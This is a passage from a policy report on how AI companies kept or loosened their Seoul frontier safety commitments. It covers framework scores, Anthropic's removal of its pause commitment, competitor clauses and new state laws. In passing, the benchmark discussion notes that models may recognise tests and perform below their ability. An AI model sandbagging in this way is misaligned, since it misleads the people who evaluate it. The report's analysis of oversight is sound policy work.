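None of the three Chinese signatories has a framework. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these very similar to the Seoul text, with promises to look for severe threats and to be open about what models can and cannot do. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

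Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that two of the missing companies, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had no published framework. The institute did not assess the other four. Unless one of those four has published one since, the list in December 2026 is still the 12 companies in the table.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, so some of the companies without a published framework may have concluded that they no longer have a frontier model. That excuse is weaker for Mistral and Z.ai, which still release large general-purpose models. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for such models, which requires signatories to give a framework to the AI Office. It may have a framework that the public cannot read, but it promised in Seoul to publish one.

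The pledge probably had some effect. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies, and by December 2025 there were 12. Several of the newer publishers, such as Naver and G42, had no obvious reason other than their promise to write a framework so soon. New laws later gave large developers another reason to have one, so the pledge does not fully explain the frameworks still in force.

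### What the frameworks contain

Each company promised to publish a framework showing how it would carry out the eight paragraphs of the commitments. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the 12 frameworks in December 2025 had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

Magic's framework had thresholds and conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment, while Amazon's and xAI's had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. Only six of the 12 frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had thresholds and conditions for halting both. So, on METR's reading, six of the 20 signatories had put in writing the main things they promised in paragraphs II and IV. All 12 frameworks had provisions for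 updating the framework.

METR recorded only whether an element was present. The most detailed assessment of the frameworks' quality is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave each company a score from 0 per cent, if it had not mentioned the subject, to 100 per cent, for the highest possible standard, and published their reasons. A company that wrote "we may consider" a step scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

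The scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

The SaferAI researchers also combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A framework with all these best practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Each of its provisions had already been accepted by at least one developer, so it is hard to argue that any single one is impractical. Adopting all of them would cost more, and a small developer might not manage it. The gap between the combined score and the median was widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), at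 75 per cent against 20. Companies can borrow most of these governance practices from other industries, so scientific uncertainty about AI does little to justify leaving them out.

The researchers scored companies against a standard that they call aspirational and that the companies had never agreed to, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company kept 18 per cent of its Seoul promises. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, and this is a possible conflict of interest. The ranking covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced.

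### The White House commitments of 2023

The 2024 commitments can be compared with eight earlier voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The Seoul and White House commitments overlap. In the introduction to the Seoul text, companies also affirmed a list of "current best practices". The list covers the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, in the same order, from testing models for dangerous behaviour to using AI on the world's greatest challenges. Ten companies signed both texts, so evidence on whether companies kept their White House promises is also evidence on whether they kept this part of the Seoul text.

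Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it and whether it reports its models' limitations. A company got a point for each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the question asked. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

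The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple, which had joined late, came last with four. The ten companies that also signed at Seoul averaged about 63 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, scored highest. They also have the most staff to write safety documents, so their lead may partly reflect better documentation.

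Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. A zero means only that a company had published no evidence, and some of the 11 may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

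Wang and colleagues' 53 per cent and SaferAI's 18 per cent can't be compared directly to judge how seriously companies took each set of promises, because the White House study set a lower bar. It gave a point for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

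Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of the uncertainty. Nobody set up a way to monitor them, and companies promised to publish something in only one of the eight. Seoul was better on publication, because companies promised to publish both a framework and information on how they were carrying it out, but it also lacked monitoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done about each point. This requirement would have been easy to add at Seoul.

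### From documents to conduct

All these studies rely mainly on what companies have chosen to publish, so they may underrate a developer with careful internal procedures and a short framework, or overrate one whose staff ignore its detailed framework. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge this, and add that they looked at whether a company had promised to do something, not whether it would do it well. A company could, for example, define its thresholds clearly but set them too high to catch a dangerous model.

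Anthropic strengthened its protections when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its framework. This was expensive and inconvenient. Two months later, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to share such results, according to the SaferAI study.

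The Future of Life Institute tries to go beyond the documents by rating how far each company has implemented its framework. Its July 2026 index rated implementation as substantial at Anthropic and Meta, and as still in progress at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. But Anthropic's rating came from the company's own answer to a survey, and the institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

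xAI's ratings show how much can depend on the survey. In the November 2025 edition, the institute listed the company's framework as substantially implemented. In 2026, xAI did not return the survey, and the institute listed its framework as in progress. The institute probably had less information the second time, or gave less weight to what xAI had told it before, since it seems unlikely that xAI undid so much of its safety work in eight months.

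Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the letter grades with caution, but it matters much less when the question is whether Mistral has published a framework, which anyone can check.

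No one can establish whether a company follows its own framework without access to its staff, test records and internal decisions, and the Seoul signatories did not promise anyone that access.

### The search for a baseline

The Seoul commitments include an obligation to publish a framework by a certain date, which is as easy to check as the ozone regime's limits on CFCs. But a company either has published or has not, so a later summit could not tighten the obligation by asking for 20 per cent more. Once a company has published, the obligation requires nothing more of it.

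The thresholds are the obvious candidate for a baseline. METR quotes several companies' definitions from late 2025, and those for biological weapons look similar at first. Anthropic's threshold was a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to obtain and use such weapons. Microsoft's was "meaningful uplift" to someone of medium skill. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021.

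OpenAI's definition has something like a base year, which most of the others lack. A base year is useful because a company that compares each new model with the latest ones already available could let the total risk rise a little every year without ever crossing its threshold. But the definition also needs to specify how large an increase counts as "meaningful". Without that, two honest teams could run the same trial, find that novices with the model completed 30 per cent more steps than novices without it, and disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

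Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, would provide numbers that are easy to compare. According to METR, Magic and xAI relied on them more heavily than most other developers. A benchmark score measures performance on the test, which is only an indirect measure of the danger to the public. The score also becomes unreliable if models recognise the test and perform below their ability.

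Scores from outside groups could be another kind of baseline. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed so that it can track companies over time, and a fall in a company's score would be a useful warning. However, scores depend heavily on what the assessor decides to measure. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Wang and colleagues' two scorers at first disagreed on almost a quarter of their answers, even though they used the same documents and the questions were simple yes-or-no ones. Two inspectors counting a country's CFC imports from the same customs records would disagree much less.

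Ozone-depleting potentials let governments add up the damage different chemicals do to the ozone layer. But AI developers and governments have no agreed way to weigh a model's help with a pathogen against its help with a cyberattack, and research may not produce one soon.

A baseline for safety practices would be easier to agree on than one for risk. Companies could report, for example, how many days outside testers had with each model before release, or the share of new models for which they published test results on launch day. If a company gave testers 10 days in 2026, 20 days would clearly be stricter and 5 looser. More testing time does not guarantee a safer model, but the cuts in CFCs were not a direct measure of damage to the ozone layer either. In the Seoul text, companies affirmed their commitment to internal and external testing for severe threats but set no minimum amount.

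## How companies have revised their safety frameworks

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they like, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all done so. Comparing old and new versions is the most direct test of whether the promises work as a ratchet, which would require each version to be at least as strict as the last.

Without a common baseline, it is hard to judge how strict a safety framework is, but a revised framework can still be checked for what it allows that the previous version ruled out. A company loosens its framework if it had promised to test its models every three months and now promises to test every six, and tightens it by adding a dangerous capability to its list. Many revisions do both, and a reworded threshold can be hard to classify as either.

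### xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which SaferAI researchers scored 12 frameworks, reports that some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. The paper adds that outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from weakening if a company publishes no list of changes. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain changes of approach, so a signatory that revises its framework without explanation breaks one of the few procedural promises it made.

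xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would finish the document within three months, but took six. The August version has unusually exact conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, and must lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to be dishonest. The second limit is very lenient, but at least everyone would notice if xAI raised it.

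Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025 and version 3.0 that September. Version 3.0 added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended safety reviews to some internal uses of models that speed up AI research. Both changes widen what the framework covers, but its wording could still be weaker elsewhere, and a company announcing a new version will naturally talk about the additions.

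When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk under the framework and left it to other policies. It also added a clause that allows it to lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic has published the fullest record of its revisions. It keeps a public log of versions with a note on each change (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since 8 July 2026, ends with a change log that goes back to the first version of September 2023. These logs make it easier to find where Anthropic has weakened its commitments than where companies that publish less have done so.

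In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic linked levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that could help with a biological weapon, for example, would need the filters and security measures of ASL-3, and Anthropic would have to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, released in October 2024, shows how a company can revise a promise after finding it awkward. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the short deadline had made its teams rush. The three-day delay probably did no harm, and better tests may be worth waiting for, but Anthropic needed no one else's agreement to make the change. The same version also added a threshold for models that can significantly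 advance AI research, so the revision did not only loosen the framework.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may well be right, but the company narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it.

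The table sorts the main changes in each version.

| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; Anthropic must argue that a model is far from each threshold | Full tests every six months instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
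| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports; public roadmap; promise to try to match rivals' better safeguards | No pause commitment; strongest security standard becomes advice to the industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None; mainly clarifications | None |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
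| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold includes somewhat smaller catastrophes | The same threshold requires a model to replace scarce experts |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report | Fewer employees have to see the full report; reports may describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier |

The change to the novel-weapons threshold is hard to classify as stricter or looser, because a model could meet either the old or the new definition without meeting the other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. In version 3.4, the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

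### The removal of the pause commitment

Anthropic kept the same central promise in every version of its safety policy up to 2.2. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's pause commitment always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's footnotes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe. Under the policy's second version, it needed only to find that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then argue to the US government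 for regulation, but it could lower its own safeguards in the meantime. It loosened the exception in this way more than a year before it dropped the pause commitment.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 and removed the commitment. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do in one column, and what it recommends for the whole industry in another. The hardest requirements moved to the industry column, including security strong enough to stop a capable state from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had previously presented as a requirement for itself.

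Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but cancelled the stronger ones it had scheduled. It promised to keep measures at least as strong as the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which is the closest the policy comes to a rule against loosening safeguards.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and the riskier ones it uses only internally, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger already posed by rivals' models, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of its directors.

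Anthropic maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with target dates. It says these are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to weaken them merely because it is failing to meet them. Governments expect something similar of one another's pledges under the Paris climate agreement.

By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the "moonshot" security research projects its roadmap called for, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met another goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters. It had compared the system's findings with those of outsiders in its reward programmes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the 19 October roadmap added the goal of producing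 a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

Reviews of this kind have set dates and mostly raise standards, a combination the summits have not produced. The weakness is that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and can change the whole arrangement. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which cannot veto a looser version under these rules.

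Since version 3.2, the trust can demand an external review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI companies closely and often criticizes them, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He reaches this conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the documents for the company's stock market listing.

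### Anthropic's argument and the replies

Anthropic's first premise, which few people dispute, is that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the developers do. If five companies can build a model that helps with a pandemic weapon, strong filters at one of them won't protect the public from the other four. Williams and Freund accept the premise but argue that if only collective action can work, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

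The second premise is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones will take the lead. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier or influence the public debate. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

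This premise holds only if the rivals are close behind, they keep going during the pause, and the careful company's influence is worth more than the risk from its own model. Anthropic accepts the first condition, because it still promises to delay if it has a clear lead. The third condition is the hardest to test, and the company has an obvious interest in believing that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead.

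Williams and Freund also argue that pausing has a benefit the premise leaves out. A company that gave up revenue because it thought its model was too dangerous would credibly warn governments, and might bring about the collective action that Anthropic wants. It would cause less alarm by admitting to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then defending the model's release.

The third premise is that when crossing a threshold means very expensive safeguards or a halt, company staff have a reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Anthropic's record gives this some support. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but said that confidently ruling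 it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one.

One remedy is to make it easier for companies to answer honestly. Another is to give the decision to someone else, as the ozone regime does by not letting a country decide for itself whether its CFC use is essential. Mowshowitz doubts that companies will respect thresholds under either version of the policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects that if a model technically crosses one in a way that looks harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think the case should not count.

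Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model passes quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The research institute RAND has said that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Promising such security does little good if no single company can provide it, although the promise could still serve as a reason to stop.

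### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

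Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying the change broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. Karnofsky's point about the wording and Mowshowitz's point about reliance can both be true. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the headline promise would have had to read the footnotes to learn how conditional it was, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct the common impression.

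The two GovAI writers viewed the change rather negatively at first, but came to see it more favourably. They compare three courses open to Anthropic when it could not meet its own standards: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise on paper while using the exception, or dropping the promise openly and adding other measures. They prefer the third, and never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Their main remaining worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything like the Risk Reports.

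Anthropic's honesty about a promise it would not have kept helps readers of its policy, but it does not help the case for a ratchet. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it dropped the most demanding requirements before they ever applied. The schedules in the ozone regime were useful because they still applied when compliance became expensive.

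### How competitor clauses work

Competitor clauses can weaken or strengthen safeguards, depending on which rival a company compares itself with. In a hypothetical case, three firms have safeguards at levels 5, 4 and 2, where a higher number means stronger protection.

| Rule that all three firms follow | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A firm may drop to its weakest rival's level | 2 | 2 | 2 |
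| A firm must at least match its strongest rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A firm must match its strongest rival if the cost is similar | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Under the first rule, Firm C sets the standard without doing anything. The other two firms can drop to level 2 without breaking a promise, and each has a commercial reason to go first. Under the second rule, Firm A sets the standard. The last row assumes that Firm B can afford Firm A's safeguards, while Firm C would have to pay several times as much for them.

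Even a rule that each firm must match its strongest rival is not a ratchet by itself. Firm A could drop from level 5 to level 4 and still match its strongest rival, and no firm would have to go above 5 if the models became more dangerous. The firms would also need to promise not to lower their own levels and have some procedure for raising the top level.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause is a more limited version of the first rule. The company may lower its requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also say publicly that it is lowering them, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the example, Firm A could drop to 3 but not to 2.

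Google DeepMind's clause in version 2.0 was looser, since the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of February 2025 built the comparison into the threshold itself, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A new model is not unique if another company has already released one that can do the same damage. The SaferAI researchers warn that measuring risk relative to competitors in this way could let standards weaken collectively over time.

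Anthropic's current policy contains a limited form of the upward rule. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a single rival adopts a significantly better safeguard at a cost that Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying.

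Suppose Anthropic is Firm B, all three firms have highly capable models, and only levels 4 and 5 count as strong. The first part does not apply, because Anthropic has no clear lead. The second does not apply either, because one weak competitor, Firm C, is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to delay. Only the third part remains, so Anthropic must try to match Firm A if it reasonably can. The strictest clauses therefore apply when Anthropic is well ahead or everyone is careful, but they do not cover a close race with one careless developer.

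Williams and Freund also identify a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of safeguards and could lower it if its competitors were lax. Under the new one, it starts with a lower level and raises it if competitors are strict or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same safeguards if companies were perfectly informed, but in practice a company rarely knows how well its rivals protect their models. When Anthropic is unsure, the new policy favours the lower level.

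### The fit with the Seoul commitments

In paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, each company promised to halt if it could not keep a model's risk below the thresholds the company had set. Anthropic's policy no longer includes this promise. Even if a Risk Report finds that the absolute risk from models like Anthropic's is high, the company may go ahead on the grounds that its own contribution is small, provided that the board and the trust approve.

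Anthropic could defend the policy by citing the sentence in the Seoul text that lets approaches evolve, and it has met the condition attached to that sentence by publishing its reasons in detail. It could also say that the thresholds in its policy mark where stronger safeguards are needed, and that the level of intolerable risk is higher. But then it would not have published the threshold for intolerable risk that paragraph II required.

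The first defence is better, and it depends on the broad reading, under which even the promise to halt may evolve. On a plain reading, version 3.4 is no longer consistent with paragraph IV. Anthropic remains free to pause, as it made clear in version 3.1, but paragraph IV describes a case in which a company must pause.

No one has the authority to decide which reading is correct, although the British and South Korean governments could ask Anthropic for an explanation, and the Swiss could put the question on the agenda in Geneva. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed the procedures in its own policy, not whether it kept its Seoul promises.

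### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index was the first edition published after Anthropic rewrote its safety framework. Anthropic had been without a pause commitment for over three months when the institute stopped collecting evidence for that edition. The index covers much more than the frameworks: the SaferAI researchers say an earlier edition had 33 indicators in six domains.

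In 2023 the institute published the open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. In November 2026 the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Given this history, the institute will probably treat the loss of a pause commitment as more serious than the GovAI writers do.

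The disagreement is over how much the Risk Reports and the roadmap make up for the lost commitment, and a single letter grade doesn't show how the grader judged that.

### The AI research threshold in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The statement was in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with two earlier versions. In the first, from October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the second, a week later, it added that this had already happened.

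Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it says is not close to happening. Or it could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, if research automation is plausibly a major cause and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. To double that rate, it would have to achieve an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough.

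Anthropic revised this definition several times before declaring that it had reached the threshold. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In version 3.1 the company clarified that it meant progress in AI, not staff productivity. In version 3.4 it specified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if AI tools were the only thing keeping progress from slowing. Anthropic says, plausibly, that the threshold has been difficult to define, but the changes mean that outsiders comparing its assessments from different months are comparing results based on different definitions.

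The company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think the model itself had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and acting on expectations is sensible because test results arrive after the research that produced them. But as Zinner points out, the public cannot check the forecasts.

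### What the policy then required

Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its plan as a company had five parts, and it had already made progress on some of them:

- carry out the ambitious security research projects;
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats from staff or from the models themselves;
- assess the models' behaviour systematically, including by studying their internal workings;
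- become better at finding ways round its own filters than the outsiders in its reward programmes;
- publish Risk Reports on all this, with at least one external review.

The industry-wide recommendations at the same threshold are far more demanding. Under them, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not misuse them either. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

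It is also unclear whether the stricter competitor clauses applied. They cover a company that has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and Anthropic declared the threshold met without saying which future models it meant or when they would arrive.

The episode weakly supports the third premise. Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold it could have kept disputing, and meeting that threshold did not require a pause. But AI research had also sped up a great deal since February, and an outside evaluator had just published its findings, so either may have prompted the declaration.

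### METR's assessment

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluator, METR, had a small team spend 11 weeks on the question between August and October. The team had access to internal performance data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

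The estimate is rough. It varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

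METR also checked Anthropic's own reporting. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

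Opinions within METR differed on the later position too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that the threshold looked already crossed on her reading of the new assessment and Anthropic's policy. The evidence is not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The measurement behind a threshold of exactly double is far less certain than the measurement behind a limit on CFCs, although the two limits look equally precise, so someone has to judge whether the threshold has been crossed, and the policy gives that decision to Anthropic.

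The outside scrutiny was still a clear improvement on 2024, when the Seoul signatories did not promise anyone this kind of access. METR had already reviewed the same part of the first Risk Report in the spring and expected Anthropic to revise the public text afterwards (METR, 2026). Anthropic opened its records voluntarily and could decline to do so next time, though its promise of external review at this threshold makes that somewhat harder.

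On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the first filing that Anthropic would not slow development on its own. The GovAI writers had also doubted that it would ever pause.

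Anthropic therefore acted more strictly than its own plan for this threshold required, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. The new pause applies to general release, whereas the old promise also covered training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, lists the company's voluntary actions alongside proposed principles for legislation. Unless a law restricts it, Anthropic can resume general releases when its own executives judge the safeguards adequate.

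## Whether legislation stops the commitments from being loosened

Three American states and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. This is the strongest evidence for a ratchet so far, because a company cannot repeal a law the way it can rewrite its own policy.

How well legislation stops companies from loosening their commitments depends on what it requires. A law may require a company to have a framework, to follow it, or to keep the framework's contents above some minimum. If the law imposes only the first two requirements, the company can still lower its standards by changing the framework.

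### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

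A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the developer's internal use of its models. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

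The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including any failure to follow the company's own framework.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but is stricter in some details. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. It must also file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state.

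Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the other two laws, but with a yearly independent audit added. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents and later publish the audit report, with redactions.

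The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor has no mandate to decide whether the company's thresholds are too high, so a developer with a weak framework and careful records could pass every year.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

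The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

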